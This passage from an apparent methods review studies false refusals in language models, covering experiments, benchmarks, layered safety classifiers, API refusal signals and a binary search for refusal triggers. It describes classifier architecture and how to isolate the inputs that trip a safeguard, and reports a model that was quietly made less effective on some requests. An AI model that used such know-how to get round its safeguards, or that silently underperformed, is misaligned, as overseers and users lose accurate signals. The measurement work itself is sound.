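The persona experiment by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues varied more factors at once. It used 15 personas and nine phrasings, so each text had 135 possible versions. The most neutral of the three tasks was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Running every version of its 3,000 sentence pairs would have taken 405,000 prompts per model, so the team instead drew about ten random combinations of persona and phrasing for each text. This gave 30,000 prompts for that task, 50,000 for rating politeness and 47,010 for rating offensiveness. The team gave the same prompts to all 16 small and medium-sized open models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

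Because personas were randomly assigned to texts, differences between personas are unlikely to come from differences between the texts. The sample is also large enough to study combinations of persona and phrasing, each of which occurs about 350 times per model in the offensiveness task.

The team ranked the four factors by how much the refusal rate varies with each. For a yes/no outcome, their measure amounts to the average distance between the refusal rate at each value of a factor and the overall refusal rate. The choice of model ranked first, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing.

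Such a ranking depends on which values are in the sample. In the offensiveness task, the two Llama 2 models refused 77 and 87 percent of the prompts and accounted for 70 percent of all refusals. On average, a model's refusal rate differs from the overall rate by 18 percentage points. Without the Llama 2 models, the average difference falls to 6 points. A team that had started with newer models would have found the choice of model much less important on this task.

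The ranking also compares personas only with one another, not with prompts that have no persona. Qwen1.5 32B refused 17.3 percent of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and none without one. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2 percent with a persona and practically none without one. Almost every refusal by these two models on this task therefore required some persona, even though "persona" ranked only third.

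The phrasing came last, but it made a very large difference in some models. Three of the nine phrasings left the answer format open, and the other six told the model to answer only with a label. The first column below comes from the paper, and the second is calculated from the models' overall rates and the number of prompts in each format.

| Model | Refusals, open format | Refusals, label only |
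|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 52.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.3% | 93.8% |

The two Llama 2 models refuse less when the format is open, although Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues mention all five models as examples of a tendency to refuse more.

The team also fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of refusal by adding up one number for each factor's value. The regression uses the same coefficient for a phrasing across all models and tasks, and has no terms for combinations of factors. On average, the label-only phrasings have coefficients about 1.1 lower than the open ones, which suggests a moderate reduction in refusals everywhere. In the offensiveness task, however, asking for a label lowered the log-odds by about 6 in Qwen1.5 32B and raised them by about 1.2 in Llama 2 7B, so the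 shared coefficient describes neither model. Fitting a separate format effect for each model would have shown this difference, and the team already had the data to do it.

The results for Qwen1.5 32B allow a complete 2 × 2 comparison of persona and format. Without a persona, the model refused nothing in either format. With one, it refused 0.3 percent of prompts in the label-only format and 52 percent in the open format. These two factors ranked third and fourth, but their interaction contrast is about 52 points. Some of that may be scoring error, because the team counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal, and several of the open prompts are yes-or-no questions about whether a certain person would classify a text in a certain way.

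Those prompts also blur the line between context and content. The team asked, for example, how "a Black person" would label a text, rather than telling the model to adopt a persona and then giving it a task. Adding the persona therefore changes the task from rating the text to predicting how a member of a particular group would rate it. A model might refuse to speak for the group but still rate the text. The experiment can show that mentioning the group changes the refusal rate, but not that the model treats users from that group differently.

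### Framing against claims

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tests how models respond to requests for deflection, which means answering a claim without engaging with it. The benchmark covers three techniques. Whataboutism points to somebody else's wrongdoing, a red herring introduces an irrelevant topic, and an ad hominem attacks the person who made the claim. Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 prompt templates and ran each combination five times on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, without a system prompt.

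The average refusal rate ranged only from 19.3 to 30.3 percent across the 80 claims, but it varied far more across the templates. GPT-5.5 never refused when the prompt asked for an example to help students recognize manipulation, and always refused when the user claimed to be running a political campaign and named the technique. Kanke concludes that the structure of a request affects refusal far more than the content of the claim.

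The two effects are measured differently. The figure for the templates comes from a single model, while the 11-point range for the claims is an average over four models, two of which hardly ever refused. For Claude and GPT-5.5 alone, the range is about 22 points. In 12 of the 15 templates, GPT-5.5's refusal rate was also within 5 points of either 0 or 100 percent, which left little room for the claims to affect it.

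The claims also didn't vary much in ways that might affect a guardrail. They include "Tokyo is the capital of Japan," "The Earth is flat" and "The United States should abolish the Electoral College." Some are false and some are controversial, but none is dangerous to discuss. Even so, Claude refused more often when the claim was a plain fact (54.3 percent) than when it was contested (38.7 percent). In a few replies it declined because the claim was true. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the topic of a fairly harmless claim matters little when someone asks for help deflecting it.

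Content can matter much more when the texts are offensive. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models the same harmless instruction, to remove the toxicity from a text while keeping its meaning. Mixtral refused 3.7 percent of texts from one English collection and 32.5 percent from another. Because the instruction was the same, the difference must come from the texts. But the collections differ in many respects, including how often they name social groups, and the study didn't vary these separately, so its finding that models disproportionately refuse texts about nationality and religion is a correlation.

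Kanke's templates change the content of the request as well as its context. A "direct" prompt asks the model to deflect a claim. The classroom prompt gives the model the role of a debate coach and asks it to "generate an example of deflection" for students. The second request is for teaching material, and between 89 and 99 percent of the replies to it named the technique they were demonstrating. Kanke acknowledges that the framings vary the role, the output format and the stated intent together.

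Other templates are much closer to minimal pairs. The political version of a prompt is the direct version with "I'm running a political campaign" in front. The manipulation version instead begins with a sentence in which the user is debating an opponent and wants to manipulate them. The prompts for red herrings and whataboutism differ only in the name and definition of the technique. (The ad hominem prompts also introduce a fictional opponent by name, so they are harder to compare.) Together these form a small factorial experiment, with 400 runs in each cell. The refusal rates for Claude Opus 4.7 were:

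| Sentence in front of the request | Red herring | Whataboutism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 14.8% |
| Running a political campaign | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| Wants to manipulate an opponent | 89.5% | 9.0% |

The sentence about manipulation raised Claude's refusals of red herrings by 88 points and, if anything, slightly lowered its refusals of whataboutism. The interaction between content and context is therefore about 94 points, one of the largest in these experiments. This qualifies the claim that content hardly matters, because the technique is part of what the user asks for, and changing it moved Claude's refusal rate by 80 points when the user wanted to manipulate someone. GPT-5.5 refused both techniques every time after either sentence, up from about 5 percent with neither.

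Kanke didn't include a neutral statement such as "I'm running a bakery" in these comparisons, so the data can't separate the effect of politics from the effect of putting any personal statement before the request.

### When a stated purpose backfires

A smaller test of context has the same gap. The post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a task in which models had to turn harmful queries into safe paraphrases of similar length and technical level. The test used 100 items, three runs and four models that are now old. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave incomplete or poorer answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

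Testing the same items with and without the phrase is a sound way to estimate its effect. But the phrase contains the word "safety", names a research field and states a purpose, and the test doesn't separate their effects. A comparison with "for linguistics research" would help separate them.

Sonnet 4.6 also refused more benign biology prompts when the system prompt included a statement vouching for the user, and earlier sections described similar effects when users claimed to be lawyers or authorized network defenders. But a stated purpose can make a model more willing to answer, as with Kanke's debate coach. None of these experiments holds the request fixed and varies only how legitimate the purpose sounds, so they don't show why some justifications reduce refusals and others increase them.

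### Changing the training data

All of these experiments take the refusal rule as given and look for the inputs that trigger it. Two training studies from 2026 instead changed the examples from which small models learned to refuse, then tested the resulting models with ordinary prompts. This lets researchers study how a trigger arises.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* proposes that models come to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests. In a training example about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, the harmless parts include the office, the filing cabinet and the request for steps. To test this, the team removed the harmful parts from such examples and checked whether models refused what was left. An existing version of Llama 3, modified to refuse very little, refused 3.6 percent of these harmless remainders. After further training on harmful requests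 paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions, it refused 71.4 percent.

The team also made three sets of paraphrases, progressively further from the original training examples. The trained model refused 70.6, 64.3 and 45.4 percent of them. This decline fits the idea that resemblance to the training data triggers refusals, although the most distant paraphrases are also shorter and vaguer.

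Another result fits the theory less well. When the team used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, as the harmless part of the training data, Llama 3 went from refusing none of a set of grade-school math problems to refusing 95.8 percent of them. Math problems have little in common with requests to steal documents, yet the model refused them more often than the distant paraphrases. Training seems to have created a broad tendency to refuse as well as specific triggers.

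The team then replaced the roughly 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples based on the triggers. Refusals of the math problems fell to 1 percent, and refusals in Koala, a collection of general user questions, fell from 57.2 to 21.1 percent. The two training sets differ greatly in size and style, so this comparison alone doesn't show that resemblance to harmful requests made the difference. A better control used looser paraphrases of the same triggers as the harmless training data. Refusals in Koala were then 54.6 percent with moderately loose paraphrases and 60.3 percent with very loose ones. Resemblance is a more convincing explanation here because the examples came from the same source. But the model trained on the close matches complied with 8 percent of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with about 4 percent for the looser versions.

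In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests fixed and varied the responses instead. They trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In one condition, the response to each harmful request began with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explained the problem. In another, the response contained only the explanation.

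Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39 percent of XSTest's safe questions after the first kind of training and 71 percent after the second. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 49 and 75 percent. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low in both conditions, although on one of the two harmful test sets it rose from 2 to 6 percent for Llama and from 0 to 6 percent for Mistral. Both kinds of training used the same requests, so the stock sentence must have caused most of the additional refusals.

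Further variants suggest that the stock sentence's position and regularity matter as well as its meaning. Llama complied with 60 percent of the safe questions when the sentence came at the end of the training responses, and with 55 percent when 15 different versions of it were used at the beginning. Another variant replaced the refusal with "Thank you for asking!" and kept the explanation. Compliance was only 44 percent, close to the 39 percent for an actual refusal. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages the model to associate superficial features of a request with a standard kind of response.

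They tested this directly with the keywords "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained one model per keyword, adding the stock sentence only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained that keyword. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions for every keyword. The table shows how often Llama complied. The control column averages the four models trained with a different keyword.

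| Keyword in the question | No stock sentence in training | Stock sentence tied to this keyword | Stock sentence tied to another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

Compliance with the "money" questions fell by 24 points compared with the model that never saw the stock sentence, the largest drop for any keyword. But compliance with these questions fell to 42 percent even when any other keyword received the sentence, so only 6 points of the drop, or three questions out of 50, are specific to "money". The keyword-specific effect averages about 11 points across the five keywords. The evidence for this effect is fairly good, because each keyword's questions had their lowest compliance in the model trained against that keyword. If the models were matched with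 the keywords at random, this would happen once in 120 times.

Of these studies, this one shows most clearly that a single word can become a trigger, because Kim and Kim chose the word and created the association themselves. It doesn't show that large commercial models acquired their triggers the same way, since those models go through far more training and many also have separate filters.

### Where the results agree and differ

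The experiments with several models all found large differences between them. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent on the same biology prompts. Two models refused the same deflection prompts about half the time, and two almost never did. An effect can even reverse direction between models, as it did with scripting in biology and with the open answer format in the persona study. A trigger found in one model therefore needs to be tested in another before it can be assumed to apply there.

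Newer models do not consistently make fewer false refusals. False refusals fell sharply from Llama 2 to Llama 3.2 and from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5, but rose from the first Gemma models to Gemma 2 and from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

The studies seem to disagree most about whether content or context matters more. Weidener and colleagues found that changing the protein could raise refusals from 25 to 100 percent, while Kanke found that changing the claim made little difference. Much of this disagreement comes from the range of content tested. The proteins ranged from ordinary human ones to regulated toxins, and the claims from harmless to mildly controversial. How much content or context appears to matter therefore depends on how widely a study varies each.

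Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.7, whose results are harder to reconcile in this way. In the biology study, replacing the system prompt changed its refusal rate by less than 6 points, even when the new prompt vouched for the user. In DeflectBench, a sentence about a political campaign changed its refusal rate for red herrings by 76 points. The ceiling in the biology test explains some of the contrast, and a sentence in the user's own message may affect refusals more than one in the system prompt.

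But the refusals also looked different. The biology refusals were mostly filtered replies, whereas in DeflectBench Claude wrote refusals that averaged 449 tokens and sometimes objected to the logic of the request. The most likely explanation is that the refusals came from two guardrails, a filter that screens for dangerous biology and the model's training, which makes its response depend on the stated purpose. If so, pooling the two sets of prompts would give an average effect of context that describes neither guardrail.

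## What can come between the rule and the refusal a tester records?

The refusal rule R describes everything a request passes through before the tester gets a reply. If Claude Opus 4.7 refuses biology prompts because of a filter and deflection prompts because of its training, then R combines at least two rules that work differently. The tester also has to classify each reply as a refusal or an answer, and classification mistakes can look like properties of the system.

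### From request to reply

A deployed system can stop a request at several points. It may reject the input before the model sees it, the model may write a refusal, or a separate classifier may stop the exchange before or during the reply.

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's API, the interface through which programs send requests to its models, signals three kinds of refusal differently. If an input fails a validation check, such as the one for copyright, the API returns an error with the code 400. If the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. If a classifier intervenes, the API reports the request as successful but gives "refusal" as the stop reason.

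The API can also return a policy area for a classifier refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and other general harms. Harmless work can trigger at least four of them, and the field stays empty if no named category fits. If the Python question came back marked "cyber", the tester would know that a classifier had stopped it, but not whether the word or the complaint had triggered the classifier.

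*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the system should allow. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example (Anthropic, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*).

The first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and sums the results into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. In training, the team averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one extreme score could not get a whole exchange classified as harmful. In use, the probe keeps a running average of the scores.

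If this score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads both sides of the conversation. The final score is a weighted sum:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05 percent, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged.

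This design can create interactions by itself. A change in wording that affects only the second classifier's score can decide the outcome only if the conversation exceeds the probe's threshold.

The design also makes it harder to separate the model from the filter around it. The probe is a separate guardrail, but it reads the model's activations, so retraining the model would change the probe's input even if the probe stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's predictions were less similar to an external classifier's than two external classifiers' predictions were to each other. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often. Other providers arrange the stages differently. According to the same paper, OpenAI's first stage only checks whether a request concerns a high-risk topic such as biology.

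### Several guardrails, one rule

Suppose an input check blocks a request with probability a. The model declines a request that gets past the check with probability m, and a later classifier stops an exchange that the model was willing to answer with probability d. The user gets an answer only if none of these happens, so

R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − d)

Each of the three probabilities may depend differently on content and context. For example, a filter might block half of all requests containing "kill" and none containing "stop", regardless of the conversation. The model behind it might decline 40 percent of requests that follow a complaint and no others, regardless of which word they contain. There is no other guardrail in this example.

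| Refusal rate | No complaint | After the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0% | 40% |
| "kill" | 50% | 70% |

The interaction contrast is 70 − 40 − 50 + 0 = −20 points, although neither the filter nor the model has an interaction. With both factors present, the filter and the model would both have refused in the same 20 percent of runs, but each of those runs counts as only one refusal.

Independent guardrails in a chain are easiest to analyze by answer rate, because the rates at which requests get past each one multiply. Half of the "kill" requests get past the filter and the model answers 60 percent of those, so 30 percent (0.5 × 0.6) get an answer. The effects therefore add exactly on the logarithm of the answer rate. A tester who suspects a chain can check whether the four answer rates multiply in this way, but a match is only weak evidence, since a single component could produce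 the same four numbers.

An early guardrail can also hide a later one. If the filter blocked "kill" every time, the tester would learn nothing about how the model treats the word.

### Using codes to separate the parts

Suppose the API marks filtered replies. After the complaint, the tester sends the "kill" question 100 times and gets 50 filtered replies, 20 refusals written by the model and 30 answers. The "stop" question gets 40 written refusals out of 100. The model's own refusal rate is 40 percent for both questions, because it only had the chance to decline 50 of the "kill" requests and it declined 20 of them. Dividing those 20 refusals by all 100 requests would make it look as if "kill" halves the model's own tendency to refuse.

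This correction works for repeated runs of one prompt if the filter and the model act independently. It is less reliable across different prompts because the filter will tend to remove the most alarming ones. The model's refusal rate on the rest is therefore probably lower than it would have been on the full set.

Codes help only if the provider discloses them and the tester records them. Weidener and colleagues relied partly on codes to argue that Anthropic's biology refusals came from the access path rather than the model's weights. When a provider discloses nothing, testers can still detect a separate guardrail from signals visible from outside, as Hackett and Garraghan found in *Behind the Refusal* (July 2026).

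A tester can also miss a refusal because another model answers the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in one of the company's apps, the app by default sends the request to an Opus model and displays a notice. On the API, customers have to turn on this "fallback". With fallback on, a script that only checks whether a reply contains an answer would record no refusal, even though a classifier had blocked the request to Fable 5.

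After a conversation on the API falls back to a substitute model, the system may send later turns straight to that model for about an hour. No classifier declines those turns, so the responses contain no refusal marker, though Anthropic still reports which model answered.

The simplest remedy is to switch fallback off when measuring refusals. Otherwise the tester should log which model produced each reply, which Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can do automatically. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* also notes that a refusal without a fallback is normally scored zero, so it looks the same as a failed task. The institute's documentation and Anthropic's differ on whether the API still reports the policy area after a successful fallback, so a tester who needs that field should check the raw responses.

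### Using a control model

Testers can also locate a guardrail by sending the same prompts by the same route to a model without the suspected guardrail. The ideal control is the same model with its filters switched off. Outsiders can rarely get this from a commercial provider, but they can run an open-weight model on their own machines and add or remove a filter.

Results are harder to compare when some models have filters and others don't. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' services, and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is reasonable because the index aims to simulate what a motivated misuser would encounter. But if a proprietary model refuses more than an open-weight one, the cause could be its training or the filter.

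### A worked case: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. That month, one person tested its classifier with 120 multiple-choice questions and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The questions were the first 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Each question ran in its own process through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The control was an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which received the same questions in the same way.

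| Subject | Fable 5 blocked | Opus 4.8 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | **43 of 120** | **0 of 120** |

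The control shows that neither Claude Code itself nor the wording of the prompt was enough to cause the blocks, because Opus 4.8 was not blocked. It can't show whether the blocks came from Fable 5's classifier or from the model, because both differ from those of Opus 4.8. The form of the refusals is better evidence on that question, since Claude Code returned an error that cited the usage policy rather than a reply written by the model.

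Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the company had launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. The earlier study had described the blocks as a misfire, but Anthropic had deliberately chosen a wide safety margin. Nobody could have determined this from the outputs.

The contrast between subject areas is convincing. Fable 5 blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics but 32 of the 45 on biology, chemistry and medicine.

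The study's most striking claim, that the classifier blocks school biology more often than virology, has much less support. If both subjects had the same true block rate, a gap at least as large as 15 blocks against 11 would occur about one time in ten (two-sided p = 0.10, Fisher's exact test). The results are compatible with a true rate as low as 78 percent for biology and as high as 92 percent for virology. Biology also had the highest block rate of three similar subjects, and the combined rate for those three was 71 percent, almost the same as virology's 73 percent. The data therefore give no sign that the classifier distinguished coursework from virology, but they don't establish that it blocks coursework more often.

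In computer security, by contrast, the study reports that the classifier "never fired", but with only 15 questions, the true block rate could still be as high as 22 percent. The overall figure of 36 percent also depends on the mix of subjects, so a test with more mathematics and less biology would have produced a lower one.

The study did not test the effect of context. Every question followed the same instruction, to reply with only the letter of the answer, so the results estimate R(x, c) for many contents and one context. They can't show whether Fable 5 would have blocked fewer biology questions from a teacher preparing a lesson, or more in a conversation about laboratory work. A tester could have checked this by sending some of the same questions in two or three different settings.

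According to the study, its rates describe one configuration at one point in time, since Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. This caveat proved correct within two months.

### Prompts that influence one another

The Fable 5 study ran each question separately. This avoids the problem behind the "refusal cascade" that Gupta reported and later traced to a shared conversation. Gupta gave four models 400 prompts under each of two system prompts, for a total of 3,200 responses. The 400 prompts were ambiguous, contradictory, nonsensical or missing information, so a good reply would often ask for clarification.

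A shared conversation can produce such a run of refusals in several ways. The model may continue the pattern of its earlier replies, or an alarming prompt may remain in the context and affect the response to the next one. Anthropic warns developers that if a classifier has stopped a turn on its API, continuing without removing or rewording that turn leads to more refusals. A tester could then record dozens of refusals that all result from one block.

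The remedy is to start a new session for every prompt and send the prompts in random order. Gupta also repeated each prompt three times with different random seeds. To study the effect of earlier turns, the tester should use the same history before every prompt in that condition.

A new conversation in a consumer app may carry over context from elsewhere. Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so Anthropic cautions that text the user never typed can trigger a block. A biologist and an accountant could therefore ask the same question in a new chat and get different results. Testing through the API avoids most of this carried-over context. Testers using an app should turn off memory and any connected data sources.

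### When the score is wrong

Most studies use software to classify replies as refusals, and small details can cause errors. In one experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the model gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between members of two groups. It often declined, but the script searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones, so the script counted the refusals as unreadable replies.

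The mistake hid the experiment's main result. In one condition, the model refused 23.8 percent of the time without a persona, but only 2.5 and 1.9 percent of the time with the two personas. Discarding the unreadable replies would have removed far more data from one condition than from the others.

Models often open their refusals with the same words, so a script that looks for known refusal phrases can miss many refusals if it fails to match one common phrase. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 refusals by the model Qwen2.5 on one set of harmful prompts began with the same apology, which contains an apostrophe. Replies can also stray from the usual wording when the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, is very high. On prompts that the models refuse without random sampling, about a fifth of the high-temperature replies quickly left the usual opening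 and no longer matched any known refusal phrase. The script would count all of these as answers, including any that decline in unusual words.

The effect of scoring errors on an experiment depends on whether they are the same in every cell. Suppose the scorer recognizes a share s of true refusals and wrongly counts a share f of answers as refusals. The recorded rate is then

s × R + f × (1 − R)

If s and f are constant, the measured interaction contrast is the true contrast multiplied by s − f. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the contrast of 32 points from the earlier invented example becomes 27. But the complaint might also lead the model to phrase its refusals more gently. If the scorer catches only 60 percent of refusals when "kill" follows the complaint, and 90 percent elsewhere, the contrast falls to 9 points. Errors that vary between prompts in this way can also create an interaction where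 none exists.

Many researchers now use a second language model as a judge instead of a list of phrases. That avoids the problem with apostrophes, but judges disagree. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two models judged the same replies and gave the same label 89.1 percent of the time. Most replies were refusals, so the two judges would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.62.

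To correct for this, the tester should have people label a random sample of replies from each cell of the experiment, then estimate s and f separately for each cell. The tester should also read the replies that the software could not classify.

### Partial answers and safe completions

Some replies are neither a refusal nor a full answer. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer it safely can, whereas earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse. Training penalizes replies that violate OpenAI's safety policies, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards the remaining replies for being helpful.

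OpenAI illustrates the difference with a technical question about setting off fireworks. Its earlier model o3 answered in full. GPT-5 apologized, declined to give specific values, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A script that looks for apologies would record GPT-5's reply as a refusal, while a judge who asked whether it was useful might record it as an answer.

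How a tester counts partial answers can change a comparison between models. Larsen sorted replies to harmful prompts into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5 percent of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78.5 percent, a difference of 14 points. Partial answers made up another 6.5 percent of Qwen's replies and 14.4 percent of Gemma's. Counting them as refusals reduces the difference to about 6 points.

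Testers should record at least three separate outcomes, namely refusals, partial answers and full answers. They should report the results with partial answers counted first as refusals and then as answers. If the conclusion changes with the count, the tester needs a finer scale, such as the share of the requested items that the reply supplies.

Even three categories would miss a reply that is just worse than it could have been. In Fable 5's original system card, the document describing the model's safety tests, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests to develop advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison) quotes Anthropic as saying that users would not see this safeguard and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users ...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead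 describes the safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model. In either case, a tester counting refusals would have recorded an answer.

After AI researchers protested, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and promised to return a reason for each refusal on the API, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. To detect a hidden restriction, a tester would have to compare the quality of the answers with that of answers to equally hard questions outside the restricted area. Even then, a drop in quality might only mean that the model is weaker on that topic.

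### Random sampling

Larsen measured how much chance affects refusals by sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open models. Larsen ran each prompt 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 2 to 15 percent of prompts that gave mixed results in Jordan's screen. Jordan ran each prompt five times, and more runs give more chances to see a rare outcome. Larsen also counted a change from a refusal to a partial answer.

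Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, 5 to 12 percent of the prompts changed label across five runs. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the computer's arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. Of the 81 prompts that changed label for Qwen 2.5 at this setting, at least nine did so only because of the judge.

Temperature 0 reduces the noise but also changes what the tester measures. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and the probability of a refusal in the four cells is 2, 10, 20 and 60 percent under ordinary sampling. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the more likely option, so the rates become 0, 0, 0 and 100 percent. The interaction contrast grows from 32 to 100 points although the model is the same. Averaging over many prompts reduces this effect, since each cell will contain some prompts with a refusal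 probability above 50 percent and some below.

It is better to test at the temperature that users get and to run each prompt several times. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run at temperature 1 matched the majority label 90.3 percent of the time, and three runs raised this to about 95 percent. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones. This advice is for finding the majority label. A tester who wants to estimate R should keep every result, because the majority label is the same whether the system refuses a prompt 55 percent of the time or every time. The tester can then calculate the number of runs with the margin-of-error formula given earlier.

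### Updates during or after the test

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. The new classifier was meant to allow educational questions in biology, so the June result of 15 blocks out of 15 is probably out of date. Anyone repeating the test with automatic switching turned on might get an answer to all 120 questions, with some answers coming from an Opus model.

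Anthropic says the update reached its own apps and developer platform on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a time, two testers could therefore have sent the same prompt to "Fable 5" and faced different classifiers. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported further changes that could give some users roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

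Anthropic announced these changes, but providers don't always announce theirs. Earlier in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), developers complained that the company had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it perform worse. The Fable 5 study used that tool, so a change to it could have altered the results even if the model and its classifier had stayed the same. Documentation also changes. Two days after publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 already had a changelog that noted its earlier description of the safeguards on language-model development.

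The effect of an update in the middle of an experiment can look like an effect of context. If a tester had sent biology questions without a complaint in July and with one in late August, the complaint would have seemed to make Fable 5 much more willing to answer. Spreading the conditions randomly over the whole test period prevents this, because an update then affects every condition about equally.

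The tester should log the date, platform, model version and client software for every run, and repeat a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. A jump in the refusal rate on that set suggests an update, and the tester can analyze the runs before and after it separately. The set should include prompts that the system refuses only some of the time, because a small update may barely change rates near 0 or 100 percent.

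## How many queries does it take to find an unknown trigger?

So far, the tester has always suspected a particular trigger, such as a word, a complaint or a protein. Often the tester has no such lead. A user pastes a long, harmless report into a chat, asks for a summary and gets a refusal, and any part of the report could be responsible. An auditor may have even less to go on when checking whether a system has a trigger that nobody has found yet. The user can usually find the trigger with few queries, but the auditor's task can be impossible, even if the refusal rule is very simple.

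Both problems involve a large number of possible combinations. Twenty features, each present or absent, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A report of 1,000 spans (stretches of text, such as words or sentences) contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can check them all.

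But a single query can test many combinations at once if adding text never turns a refusal into an answer, a property called monotonicity. Every efficient search relies on an assumption like this. Under monotonicity, if the system answers a prompt containing 500 of the spans, the tester can rule out all 124,750 pairs among them.

### Halving a refused prompt

Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 spans triggers the refusal. The tester sends the same request with only the first 500 spans. If the system refuses, the trigger is among them, and if it answers, the trigger is in the other 500. The tester then splits the half that contains the trigger and repeats the test. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten queries are enough to find the trigger.

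This only works if the trigger causes refusals whatever text surrounds it. The shortened report also mustn't cause refusals for a new reason, such as looking garbled. And the system has to respond the same way every time. If it doesn't, the tester can repeat each query. Suppose the system refuses 60 percent of the time when the trigger is present and 2 percent of the time when it is absent. If the tester runs each step's query 15 times and treats three or more refusals as a sign of the trigger, the chance of at least one error in the ten steps is at most about 3 percent. The search then takes 150 queries.

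Sending both halves at every step doubles the number of queries but tests the assumption that there is a single trigger. If the system refuses both halves, each contains enough to cause a refusal. If it answers both, the refusal probably requires a combination of spans from the two halves, although the length of the full report could also be the cause.

Finding such a combination can take few queries. Suppose the system refuses only when two particular spans are both present, one in each half of the report. The tester first uses two queries to show that neither half is enough alone. They then keep the second half complete and search the first half, which takes nine queries. Finally, they keep only the span they found there and search the second half in nine more. The total is 20 queries, although the report contains almost half a million pairs of spans. The search is short because the tester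 starts with a prompt that already contains the whole trigger.

### When deletion misleads

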